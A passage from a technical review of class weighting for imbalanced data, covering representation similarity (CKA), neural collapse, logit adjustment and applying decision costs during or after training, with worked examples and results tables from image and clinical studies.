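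These failures don't show that weights would have done better, because the training data in the digit and skin-lesion experiments contained no exceptions to the cue, and so no rare group to weight. A more informative test would use a cue with a few exceptions. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network on digits whose colour matched the class 99.5 percent of the time. Retraining raised its worst-group accuracy from zero to 80.4 percent, compared with 94.5 percent for a network trained on digits whose colours were unrelated to the class. They did not test whether giving the exceptions more weight during training would have closed the gap.

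## Direct measurements of hidden layers

Fitting a new classifier to frozen features shows how well they separate the classes, but not where networks trained with two different methods begin to diverge. Researchers can look for that point by passing the same images through both networks and comparing each layer's outputs. Matching features by number doesn't work, because feature 12 in one network doesn't generally correspond to feature 12 in another, even if the networks differ only in their random seeds.

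### Centered kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, got around this problem by comparing relations between images. Their measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), is high when pairs of images that are similar in one network are also similar in the other. Let X be a table of one network's features, with a row for each image and a column for each feature, and let Y be the same table for the other network. After subtracting the mean from every column,

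CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 0 when no feature of one network varies linearly with any feature of the other. It is 1 when the two sets of features differ only by a rotation and an overall scale.

Suppose network A has a single feature, which is 1 on two X-rays with pneumonia and −1 on two healthy ones. Network B has the same feature and a second one, which is 1 for patients lying down and −1 for patients standing. Each pair of X-rays includes one patient lying down and one standing. If X holds A's features and Y holds B's, then YᵀX has the entries 4 and 0, XᵀX is 4, and YᵀY has two 4s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. CKA is 16 / (4 × 4√2), or 0.71. If the second feature were a tenth as large, CKA would rise above 0.999, although a classifier could still use that feature by giving it a larger coefficient.

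CKA therefore mostly reflects the directions in which the features vary most, and it can almost completely miss a rare class. For example, two networks might process 1,000 X-rays, ten of which show pneumonia. Both networks have a feature that is 1 if the patient is lying down and −1 if the patient is standing, but only one also has a feature that is 1 for pneumonia and 0 otherwise. If half the patients with pneumonia and half of those without it are lying down, CKA is above 0.9999, even though one network can't detect the disease at all. With 500 pneumonia cases, CKA would be 0.97.

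Measures that resist outliers could make it harder to detect how class weights affect rare classes. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proposes measures based on the order of similarities, and argues that a reliable measure should stay close to 1 when 98 percent of the points are unchanged. But if a disease appears in 1 percent of the images, a study of class weights needs to detect changes in those few images.

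A low CKA can also be misleading. A linear classifier can compensate for stretching in any direction of feature space, but such stretching can change CKA, which is unaffected only by rotation and uniform scaling. Davari and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, easily changed CKA values without substantially changing what the models did. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that two networks can rank all the distances between images in the same order and still fail a test based on CKA.

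CKA works well for finding matching layers. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer network from different random seeds and looked for each layer's closest match in the other copies. CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3 percent of the time. Older measures based on canonical correlation, most of which are unaffected by stretching as well as rotation, reached at most 15.1 percent.

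### Nine losses on ImageNet

*Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, by Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, used CKA to find which layers the training loss affects. They trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine losses, and compared 18 of them, two for each loss. The early layers were very similar whatever the loss. Consistent differences appeared only from about block 13 of 16. In the last few layers, two networks trained with cross-entropy resembled each other more than either resembled a network trained with another loss, so random seeds can't explain the differences. Inception v3 also gave the same result.

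They also measured how tightly the final features of each class cluster:

class separation = 1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance between all images)

The distance between two images is one minus the cosine of the angle between their features. Complete neural collapse would give a separation of 1. The table compares separation with accuracy on ImageNet and on Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 types of car. The "frozen" column gives accuracy on the cars when only a new linear classifier was fitted to them, and the last column gives accuracy when the whole network was fine-tuned.

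| Loss | ImageNet | Class separation | Cars, frozen | Cars, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.35 | 60.3% | 91.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.42 | 54.8% | 91.2% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9% | 0.43 | 56.1% | 91.8% |
| Dropout on the final features | 77.5% | 0.46 | 54.7% | 91.2% |
| Logit normalization | 77.8% | 0.52 | 45.4% | 91.2% |
| Extra weight decay on the final layer | 77.7% | 0.57 | 50.3% | 91.5% |
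| Penalty on large logits | 77.7% | 0.60 | 48.3% | 91.2% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 36.7% | 91.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 15.3% | 91.4% |

Every alternative loss separated the ImageNet classes more than cross-entropy did and produced frozen features that were worse for telling cars apart. Across eight new tasks, the rank correlation between class separation and average accuracy with frozen features was −0.93. A likely reason is that a network that represents all sports cars similarly discards the differences between models of sports car.

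Changing the temperature of a single loss, cosine softmax, gave the same trade-off. Raising the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08 increased class separation from 0.56 to 0.77 and left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6 percent, but accuracy at classifying cars from frozen features fell from 45.1 to 25.7 percent. New ImageNet classifiers fitted to 40,000 held-out images, however, did better with the more separated features. A frozen-feature test can therefore rank two networks differently depending on whether it uses the training classes or new ones.

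The trade-off extended to chest X-rays, which look very different from ImageNet photographs. In a test on 22,431 X-rays, features learned with cross-entropy were significantly better than those learned with any other loss for four of five conditions, and tied for best on the fifth.

Fine-tuning removed nearly all of these differences. Average accuracy over the eight tasks was 86.2 percent after pretraining with cross-entropy and between 85.1 and 86.4 percent with the other losses. The losses had mainly affected the late layers, which fine-tuning changes a great deal anyway.

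None of the nine losses weights classes. The squared error includes a weight, but it sets the importance of the correct output relative to the incorrect ones and is the same for every class. The results therefore apply to class weighting only by analogy. The analogy suggests looking for an effect in the late layers first, but it could fail because class weights change which images influence training most. If recognizing a rare class requires detecting fine textures that the common classes don't require, the weights could affect earlier layers too.

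### Weights that aim for equal losses

Wang, Tong and colleagues measured the last layer of networks trained with several kinds of loss weights. They based their own weights on the fact that all classes have the same average loss in the symmetric arrangement of neural collapse. The losses are equal because every example has one logit value for its own class and another for all the remaining classes, and these two values don't depend on the class. The team also proved that training can't converge to the symmetric arrangement if the class losses stay unequal.

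They concluded that weights should aim for equal losses. For each class c in the current batch of training images, they choose the weight w_c that minimizes

(w_c L_c − L̄)² + α (w_c − 1)²

Here L_c is the average loss of class c in the batch, L̄ is the mean of these averages, and α sets how strongly the formula pulls the weight toward 1. The solution is

w_c = (L̄ L_c + α) / (L_c² + α)

A second factor divides the weight by the number of batches in which the class has appeared so far, which favours rare classes.

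The argument has two gaps. First, equal losses are necessary for neural collapse but don't guarantee it, because the asymmetric arrangement that Thrampoulidis and colleagues derived for imbalanced data also gives every example the same pattern of logits, and so the same loss. Second, the formula equalizes the weighted losses, while the theorem concerns the unweighted ones. The networks trained with cross-entropy used α = 0, which reduces the weight to L̄ / L_c. A class with twice the average loss then gets half the normal weight, which does not obviously help bring its loss down.

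The weights still worked well. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on long-tailed CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs and compared their method with plain cross-entropy and seven existing methods. The table gives accuracy averaged over three runs.

| Method | Imbalance ratio 50 | Ratio 100 | Ratio 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no weights | 45.51% | 41.62% | 36.78% |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 47.66% | 38.19% | 25.25% |
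| Inverse square-root weights | 47.85% | 42.45% | 35.69% |
| Effective-number weights | 48.11% | 43.34% | 39.05% |
| Focal loss | 48.71% | 42.13% | 38.22% |
| Range loss | 48.21% | 43.03% | 38.51% |
| Influence-balanced loss | 48.02% | 45.14% | 40.55% |
| Two-component weights | 50.19% | 45.35% | 40.57% |
| Equal-loss weights | 52.59% | 47.88% | 43.14% |

Range loss adds a term that pulls each class's features together and pushes class centres apart. The influence-balanced loss gives less weight to examples that strongly influence the decision boundary. The two-component method uses a small balanced dataset to learn an extra weight for each training example.

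At a ratio of 200, where inverse-frequency weights cost 11.5 points, the milder square-root weights cost only 1.1.

### Whether the geometry explains the gain

Wang and colleagues tracked three measures of neural collapse during training at an imbalance ratio of 100. The first is the scatter of features within classes relative to the spread between class means, which ended low for most methods. The second is how far the classifier vectors are from the symmetric arrangement, and the third is how far the classifier vectors and class means together are from it. The equal-loss weights gave the lowest final values on the second and third measures and the most equal class losses.

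These measurements provide less evidence about the features than they seem to. Only the first measure depends on the features alone, and the new method barely differed from the others on it. The second depends only on the classifier, and the third could improve because the classifier changed, the features changed, or both.

Results from networks with a fixed classifier also make it doubtful that the geometry of the classifier caused the gain. An earlier method, ETF-DR, fixes the classifier vectors in the symmetric arrangement from the start, so the second measure is perfect by design. It reached 45.3 percent accuracy at a ratio of 100, less than the 47.9 percent from equal-loss weights with an ordinary classifier. Adding equal-loss weights to ETF-DR raised its accuracy to 47.0 percent, although the arrangement of the classifier vectors could not improve further. The comparison isn't exact,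 because ETF-DR also uses a different loss.

The strength and timing of the weights offer simpler explanations. At an imbalance ratio of 100, the training set has about 11,000 images, or about 42 batches of 256. A class with 500 images appears in nearly every batch and a class with five images appears in about five, so the factor for rare classes favours the smallest class over the largest by only about 9 to 1, compared with 100 to 1 for inverse-frequency weights. The rare-class factor alone raised accuracy from 41.6 to 45.4 percent, and the batch formula alone raised it to 46.7 percent.

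The equal-loss weights also took effect only after a period of ordinary training. Cao and colleagues had already found that even inverse-frequency weights work better when added late than when used from the start. If the competing weights applied from the first pass, part of the new method's advantage could come from delaying its weights.

The equal-loss weights raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-LT from 44.1 to 46.4 percent, but accuracy on the rarest classes was still only 8.3 percent. Kang and colleagues had reached 27.0 percent on those classes with a similar network by retraining its classifier. The equal-loss weights evidently left much of the final layer's bias in place. The study reports no frozen-feature test, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the features.

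### Weighted and unweighted networks side by side

*Cost Sensitive Learning of Deep Feature Representations from Imbalanced Data* (2015) proposed using class-dependent costs during training to adapt a network's intermediate features as well as its classifier. To test whether weighting changes these features, a researcher could train several networks with weights and several without, then compare their layers on balanced held-out images. Evidence of a change would require lower CKA similarity between weighted and unweighted networks than between networks that differ only in their random seeds. Published comparisons of this kind seem to be very rare. *When resampling/reweighting improves feature learning in imbalanced classification* (2024), a theoretical study of a toy model, notes that the effect of imbalance on features is still not thoroughly understood.

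The closest experiments compare cross-entropy with losses designed for imbalanced data. In *Understanding CNN Fragility When Learning With Imbalanced Data*, Dablain, Jacobson and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-32 networks on CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100, using cross-entropy, focal loss and the margin loss of Cao and colleagues. They then froze the features and fitted new classifiers on the full, balanced training set.

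| Loss | Rarest class, training images | Rarest class, test images | All classes, test images | All classes, new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 96.0% | 62.3% | 72.6% | 78.6% |
| Focal loss | 98.0% | 39.3% | 70.2% | 80.4% |
| Margin loss | 100.0% | 72.9% | 77.8% | 80.3% |

All three networks nearly memorized the 50 training images of the rarest class. Their overall test accuracy differed by up to 7.6 points, but by only 1.8 points with new classifiers, so most of the difference was in the final layer. All three remained at least about 12 points below a network trained on balanced data, which reached 92.7 percent. The losses did not make up for the shortcomings of the features, though the balanced network also had about four times as many training images.

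Dablain and colleagues also compared the average size of the strongest features in training and test images. The difference was 5.3 times as large for wrong predictions as for correct ones with cross-entropy, and 5.2 times as large with focal loss, so the focal factor hardly changed this pattern. A link between unusual features and errors is unsurprising, however, because the final layer bases its predictions on the features.

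Rare classes tend to have a wider gap between training and test features under every loss tested so far. Dablain, Krawczyk and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Augmentation for Imbalanced Deep Learning*, measured how far each feature's range in the test images extends beyond its range in the training images. On all four datasets, this gap tended to grow as classes got rarer, whether the network was trained with cross-entropy, focal loss, an asymmetric loss, or the margin loss with class weights added late.

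Part of that gap comes from sample size. Suppose a feature follows the same bell curve in training and test images. The largest of 50 training values will typically be about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 1,000 test values about 3.2. A class with 50 training images would therefore show a gap even if its features generalized perfectly, while a class with 5,000 would show almost none.

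*Dual Compensation Residual Networks for Class Imbalanced Learning* (2023) compares class means instead of ranges, and again finds a larger distance between training and test features for rarer classes. The test features of rare classes tended to drift toward common classes that look similar. The mean of a few images is also imprecise, but chance alone would not produce such a consistent direction. A network might therefore place a new image of a rare disease near images of a common disease that resembles it.

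Dablain, Krawczyk and colleagues refitted the final layer in the same way for all four losses and still found some differences. Their method creates artificial training points between rare examples and their nearest neighbours from other classes. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 75.8 percent with features from cross-entropy and 78.7 percent with features from the margin loss and class weights introduced late in training. On CIFAR-100, cross-entropy features did slightly better, with 57.9 percent against 57.3 percent. Accuracy varied by up to 2 points between samples of the training data, so only the CIFAR-10 difference exceeded this variation. That difference could come from the margins instead of the class weights.

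## Applying costs in training or after it

Frozen-feature tests show what a network has learned, but a developer also needs to know whether applying costs during training or afterwards leads to better decisions. The most direct way to compare them is to train one network with the costs and one without, apply the costs to the second network's probabilities, and score both on the same objective.

### Two policies, one objective

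Autor and colleagues made this comparison with weights of 99 to 1 in favour of a chosen class. They trained some networks on weighted cross-entropy and others on plain cross-entropy. They then converted the second group's probabilities with the formula for the ideal weighted model, a step they call ex post weighting. Their main score was the weighted loss on test images, the same loss that weighted training minimizes on training images.

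One task used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with a single disease or with no finding. The network had the same design as CheXNet, was also pretrained on ImageNet, and trained for 40 passes through the data. In separate experiments, the team emphasized pneumonia, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and they also tried inverse-frequency weights. For the other task, they fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They emphasized the hardest class in each dataset, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100.

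The weights were scaled so that a model given only the class frequencies would have the same loss with and without them. This kept the gradients of the two policies roughly comparable in size. The table averages the best result from each of five runs. Each test image scores its class weight if the answer is correct and zero if it is wrong. The decision score is the average over all test images, so higher is better.

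| Emphasized class | Loss, weighted training | Loss, ex post weighting | Decision score, weighted training | Decision score, ex post weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
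| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Ex post weighting, which applies the costs after training, had a lower loss than weighted training in all seven comparisons. The loss was 7 percent lower for pneumonia, 27 percent lower for cats and 1.4 percent lower for infiltration. Except for infiltration, the worst run of ex post weighting had a lower loss than the best run of weighted training.

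The gains in final decisions were smaller, and there were none for cardiomegaly and infiltration. A better probability estimate changes a decision only if it moves a case across a decision boundary. The decision score for pneumonia also depends on very few patients. About 0.3 percent of the X-rays showed pneumonia, so the test set probably had around 55 such images, each counting as much as 99 others.

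For pneumonia, the team also scored the unweighted network's probabilities without adjusting them. These probabilities did worst on both the weighted loss and the decision score. A developer who trains without weights and then forgets to apply the costs therefore gets worse results than one who trains with weights.

### Why weighting might weaken learning

Autor and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing between two goals of training, which are learning to tell cases apart and choosing outputs that suit the costs. They argue that weighting the loss leads to the right outputs but can make the loss fall less when the network learns something new.

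Take two classes, with weight w_1 on pneumonia and w_0 on its absence. Suppose that what the network has learned about a patient implies a probability q of pneumonia. The best output is then p = w_1 q / (w_1 q + w_0 (1 − q)), and the expected weighted loss at that output is

L(q) = −w_1 q log p − w_0 (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The slope of this loss is

L′(q) = −w_1 log p + w_0 log(1 − p)

The output p also changes with q, but this doesn't affect the slope because p already minimizes the loss. With weights of 99 to 1, p exceeds 0.9 for every patient whose risk is above about 8 percent. For most of these patients, the first term is small despite its large weight because log p is close to zero, and the second is small because w_0 is small. The loss is therefore nearly flat over most of the range, and learning more about a patient barely lowers it. If only pneumonia counts, the network can minimize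 the loss by outputting 1 for everyone, without learning anything about the patients.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose one sign on the X-ray splits patients with a 50 percent risk into two equal groups, with risks of 10 and 90 percent. Another sign splits patients with a 1 percent risk into a small group with a 10 percent risk and a large group, about 91 percent of these patients, with a 0.1 percent risk. The table gives the average fall in loss per patient when the network learns each sign. The weights are 1.98 and 0.02, which average 1.

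| What the sign reveals | Fall in unweighted loss | Fall in weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% risk becomes 10% or 90% | 0.368 | 0.017 |
| 1% risk becomes 0.1% or 10% | 0.019 | 0.016 |

Weighting removes about 95 percent of the benefit of learning the sign for the 50 percent patients, but only 18 percent of the benefit for the 1 percent patients. The reason lies in the curvature of L, which determines how much the loss falls after a small refinement of q. Weighting multiplies the curvature by

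w_1 w_0 / (w_1 q + w_0 (1 − q))

This factor is 1/25 at a risk of 50 percent, 1 at a risk of 1 percent and 1.8 at a risk of 0.1 percent. Weighting thus shifts learning towards patients whose risk is near or below the decision threshold of 1 percent. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weights can strengthen the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities. They add that raising all the weights together would not restore the lost incentive, because developers would have to reduce the learning rate to match.

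### Testing the explanation

The differences between diseases do not fit this argument well. If we treat each disease as a two-class problem and scale the weights as the team did, the curvature factor at the average risk is about 0.9 for pneumonia and 0.13 for infiltration, which is much more common. Weighting should therefore have weakened learning far more for infiltration than for pneumonia. Yet of the four diseases, infiltration showed the smallest difference between the policies and pneumonia the largest.

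Noise is another possible explanation. In classical regression, an unweighted estimate is more precise than a weighted one when all the observations are equally noisy. Autor and colleagues reject this explanation because the unadjusted predictions from unweighted training did worse than the predictions from weighted training. But the unadjusted predictions estimate q rather than the weighted probability, so they would score badly on the weighted loss however precise they were.

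A rough measure of precision is (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i², the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average. For the roughly 64,000 training X-rays, this number is about 7,900 when the weights emphasize infiltration and between 2,500 and 3,500 when they emphasize any of the other three diseases. This is consistent with the small difference for infiltration, but four diseases are too few to be conclusive.

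The team also picked the best point in each run by its score on the test data, which makes all the losses in the table somewhat too low. This bias can't explain the pneumonia result, because ex post weighting had the lower loss after every pass in every run. However, both policies used the same standard training settings, and a learning rate tuned for the weighted loss might have narrowed the gap.

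The experiment does not show that the networks' features differed. Autor and colleagues define what a network has learned as the information about the class in its output probabilities. By this definition, a network with excellent features and a badly fitted final layer has learned little. The weighted loss also penalizes poor calibration, and the team did not recalibrate the weighted networks' outputs, so recalibrating them on held-out data could remove some of the gap. Refitting the final layers of both networks on the same data would show whether the gap comes from the features or from the final layers and their calibration.

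The size of the effect may depend on the number of classes. In an earlier study with two classes (pneumonia or no pneumonia), three of the same researchers found a statistically significant but practically small difference. They conclude that the problem grows with the complexity of the task.

### The link to AI alignment

Autor and colleagues draw a lesson from their result for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Much of that work concerns how to state human goals correctly. In their experiments the goal was stated exactly, as a cost ratio of 99 to 1, but training on it directly still gave worse results by that measure. They conclude that developers should consider both whether an objective describes the right goal and what it leads a system to learn.

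Results from classifiers support only a limited version of this lesson. A developer can use a simple formula to adjust a classifier's probabilities for new costs instead of training on those costs. The study does not cover systems that act over many steps or interact with people, for which such a formula may not exist. The team also says it does not think these classifiers have learned goals of their own.

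### The same logit adjustment, early or late

Logit adjustment allows a cleaner comparison than class weights, because the same constants can enter the loss or wait until after training. Menon and colleagues show how the two versions are related. Let f_y be the logits of a network that trains with the adjustment inside the loss, and define

g_y = f_y + τ log π_y

The adjusted loss of f is the ordinary cross-entropy of g, and f predicts from g_y − τ log π_y. Training f with the adjustment is therefore the same as training g without it and subtracting τ log π_y from g_y afterwards.

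If the final layer has an offset b_y for each class, g is the same network as f with offsets of b_y + τ log π_y, and the gradients are identical. The policies then differ only in where the offsets start. A network trained on the adjusted loss with offsets that start at zero follows the same path as an ordinary network whose offsets start at τ log π_y. This equivalence fails if weight decay applies to the offsets or if the final layer has no offsets.

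Starting values can matter, as Lin and colleagues found with their object detector, but changing them has a much weaker effect than applying a class weight. This helps explain why balanced softmax and plain cross-entropy produced such similar features in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

Adjusting the logits after training depends more on calibration. Subtracting log π_y gives the right answer only if the network's outputs approximate true probabilities, and large networks are often overconfident. Menon and colleagues therefore subtract τ log π_y and allow τ to differ from 1. This gives the same decisions as dividing the logits by τ and then subtracting log π_y. They suggest choosing the τ that gives the best-calibrated outputs on held-out data.

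Adjustment during training does not always remove all of a model's bias. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates a trained model's remaining bias toward each class from its average predicted probabilities and corrects for it. This raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points in all 12 published models in the comparison, all of which already used some method for long-tailed data.

Correcting twice for the same imbalance can reduce accuracy. Shi and colleagues combined their augmentation method with balanced sampling, logit adjustment, or both on long-tailed CIFAR-100. Overall accuracy was 45.8 percent with balanced sampling, 47.2 with logit adjustment and 45.0 with both. Using both raised accuracy on the rarest classes to 31.4 percent but cut it on the common classes to 48.7 percent, from over 62 percent with either method alone.

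### Costs that vary from case to case

A single class weight treats every missed case as equally bad, but in fraud detection the money lost depends on the size of the transaction. If checking a transaction costs 10 euros and missing a fraud costs the full amount, the threshold on the probability of fraud that minimizes the expected cost is 10 divided by the amount. That is 1 percent for a transaction of 1,000 euros and 50 percent for one of 20 euros.

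Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, in *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?*, compared ways of handling costs that vary from case to case on nine real datasets. A developer can weight each training example by its cost, train directly on the expected cost of the predictions, or train as usual and then give each case its own decision threshold. The decision rule generally affected the final cost more than the training loss did. Using case-specific thresholds after ordinary training was also generally more effective than combining them with cost-sensitive training.

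This study compares the costs of decisions, not what the models learned, but it tests late adjustment on a wider range of problems than the image experiments do. It also gives the main argument for applying costs during training instead. A model needs to be accurate only where accuracy affects decisions, so a loss that includes the costs could direct the model's limited capacity to those cases. Costs that vary between examples can also tilt a linear classifier's boundary, whereas in the simplest case class costs only shift it.

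### What balancing does to clinical risk estimates

Doctors often need the probability itself, and rebalancing the training data distorts it. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) showed this in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, using data on 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, about 20 percent of which were malignant. They fitted logistic regressions to the original data and to versions balanced by discarding benign cases, copying malignant ones or creating artificial malignant ones.

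All the models ranked patients about equally well. Given a woman with a malignant tumour and another with a benign one, each model gave the first woman the higher risk about 79 to 80 percent of the time. But balancing made the risk estimates much too high. The average error in the log-odds was close to zero without balancing and between 1.3 and 1.5 with it. The ideal formula gives an error of log 4.2, or 1.44, because the training data had 4.2 benign tumours for each malignant one. An error of that size would turn a true risk of 20 percent into an estimate of about 51 percent.

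Balancing appeared to help as long as the threshold stayed at 50 percent, where the standard model detected only 31 percent of malignant tumours. Lowering the standard model's threshold to 19 percent, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, gave about the same result as balancing. With either method, the models detected 69 to 75 percent of malignant tumours and cleared 74 to 78 percent of benign ones.

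van den Goorbergh and colleagues then counted the benefit of each treatment decision. For a threshold t and N patients, the net benefit is

(true positives − t / (1 − t) × false positives) / N

A doctor who treats patients whose risk is 10 percent or more accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so net benefit subtracts one ninth of a true positive for each false positive. At thresholds of 30 percent or more, the balanced models had a negative net benefit, meaning that treating nobody would have been better than acting on their inflated risk estimates.

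The models in this study had only three predictors and learned no features, so the study can't rule out a benefit from weighting in deep networks. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* cites work by Welvaars and colleagues in which resampling appeared to help some machine-learning methods rank patients better, although the models often overestimated risk.

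Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2026) prove in *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* that changing the proportions of two classes shifts the true log-odds of every case by the same amount, as class weights do in the ideal model, and so leaves the ranking of cases unchanged. For fitted logistic regressions, they give a heuristic argument and a simulation in which reweighting changed little except the intercept.

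Their classifier works on features that an encoder has already computed, so the result doesn't show whether weighting would have changed the encoder. They also show how to alter the ranking on purpose by adding artificial examples near the decision boundary. This changes the mix of cases within a class, which a uniform class weight can't do.

### Weights that move errors between groups

Developers also use weights to make a model's errors more equal between groups of people, and the same shift in log-odds can have a hidden drawback. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) studied a common scheme that weights each example from group s with outcome c by P(s) P(c) / P(s, c). In the weighted data, the outcome is equally common in every group.

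In a simulation of 3,000 datasets, a minority group made up 20 percent of the population and had a disease rate of 13.5 percent, compared with 10 percent for the majority. Without weights, a logistic regression missed a smaller share of cases in the minority group than in the majority. Weighting reduced the difference in miss rates from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points. But about three quarters of this reduction came from missing more cases in the minority group, where the miss rate rose from 30.7 to 36.8 percent, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group.

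The weights moved each group's log-odds towards the rate in the whole population. The majority largely determines that rate, so the minority's log-odds moved further, falling by 0.26. The same happened with five other types of model, including a small neural network, and overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points in every case. A developer who looked only at accuracy and the gap between groups would have missed the harm.

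Ionescu and colleagues suggest choosing a separate threshold for each group when the goal is equal miss rates. This makes the trade-off explicit, because someone has to decide how many cases the model will miss in each group. Their simulation assumes accurate labels, but if doctors underdiagnose the disease in one group, raising that group's predicted risk could correct for the missed diagnoses in the data.

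### Models that nobody retrains

With some models, users can apply costs only after training. TabPFN-2.5 is a network that its developers trained on artificial tables of data. A user gives it labelled rows and a new row to classify, and it makes a prediction without changing its parameters, so the user has no training loss to weight.

In *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*, McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar (2026) tested four corrections on 11 two-class datasets. The rare class made up 5 to 30 percent of the labelled rows, and the test sets were balanced. For thresholding, they lowered the cut-off from 0.5 to the rare class's share.

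| Method | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy on the worse class |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 71.0% | 44.6% |
| Lower threshold | 79.3% | 72.9% |
| Discarding common rows | 77.9% | 73.7% |
| Adding artificial rare rows | 69.1% | 40.7% |
| Copying rare rows | 62.1% | 25.9% |

Discarding rows did almost as well as moving the threshold, and it reduces the computation needed for predictions. Copying rows made results worse, probably because the repeated rows led the model to fit the rare class as if it were concentrated at a few points.

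McDowell and colleagues report that the model is well calibrated when its labelled rows are balanced and favours the common class when they are unbalanced, but they measured this on balanced test data. Even a perfect model would appear to favour the common class on such data if its predictions were based on the class proportions in its labelled rows, which is why the simple threshold works so well. On one dataset, the correction raised balanced accuracy only from 50.0 to 50.4 percent, because the model could barely tell the classes apart and changing the threshold can't fix that.

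### When to apply costs after training

Applying costs after training is better when they are uncertain, change over time or differ between users. A hospital short of beds may want fewer false alarms in winter than in summer, and two doctors may disagree about how many unnecessary scans are worth one early diagnosis. The hospital and both doctors can use the same predicted probabilities with different thresholds. With several possible diagnoses, the equivalent rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost.

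A network trained with class weights can also serve users with other costs, because dividing its outputs by the weights recovers the original probabilities if the network is close to ideal. This can fail with more complicated costs. Autor and colleagues generalize the weighted loss to include a value for each answer under each true class. Suppose a hospital treats bacterial and viral pneumonia the same way, so it assigns each answer the same value for both. The loss is identical for the two labels, so training does not teach the network to separate them. If a new drug later makes the distinction important, no formula can recover the two probabilities from the outputs.

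Applying costs after training mainly requires calibrated probabilities near the decision threshold, which can be hard to check for a rare disease. If 1,000 patients each have a true risk of 1 percent, about 10 will have the disease on average, but the actual number will often be anywhere from 4 to 16. A hospital with a threshold of 1 percent therefore needs many thousands of held-out patients to check the probabilities near it. Choosing the threshold with the lowest total cost on held-out data only requires a model that ranks patients well by risk, but the data must still include enough positive cases.

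### When to apply costs during training

If the network gives two patients the same score, no threshold can separate them. Weighted training therefore has an advantage when it makes the network learn something useful that it would otherwise miss.

The two signs in the earlier example show how this could happen. Suppose there are ten patients at 1 percent risk for every patient at 50 percent, and the network is so small that it can learn only one sign. For each patient at 50 percent risk, learning the sign that splits those patients lowers the total unweighted loss by 0.368, while learning the sign for the 1 percent patients lowers it by 0.193, so the unweighted network learns the first sign. But with a threshold of 1 percent, the hospital flags the patients in the 50 percent group whether their risk is 10, 50 or 90 percent, so learning that sign changes no decisions.

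The corresponding reductions in the weighted loss are 0.017 and 0.158, so the weighted network learns the sign for the low-risk patients. The hospital can then clear about 91 percent of them. If a false alarm costs 1 and a missed case costs 99, the expected cost per low-risk patient falls from 0.99 to 0.17. The shift in emphasis that weakened learning in the middle of the range helps here.

Weights can also matter when training is short, because they can help a network learn rare classes sooner, as they did in the experiment with four digit classes of unequal size.

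A shortage of data is a less reliable reason to apply costs in training, because heavy weights often harmed image networks that had to learn rare classes from only a few images. In such cases a developer can tune the strength of the weights. The developer should compare the resulting networks on held-out data using the real costs, after recalibrating each network and finding its best threshold. Otherwise, a change of offset could be mistaken for better learning.
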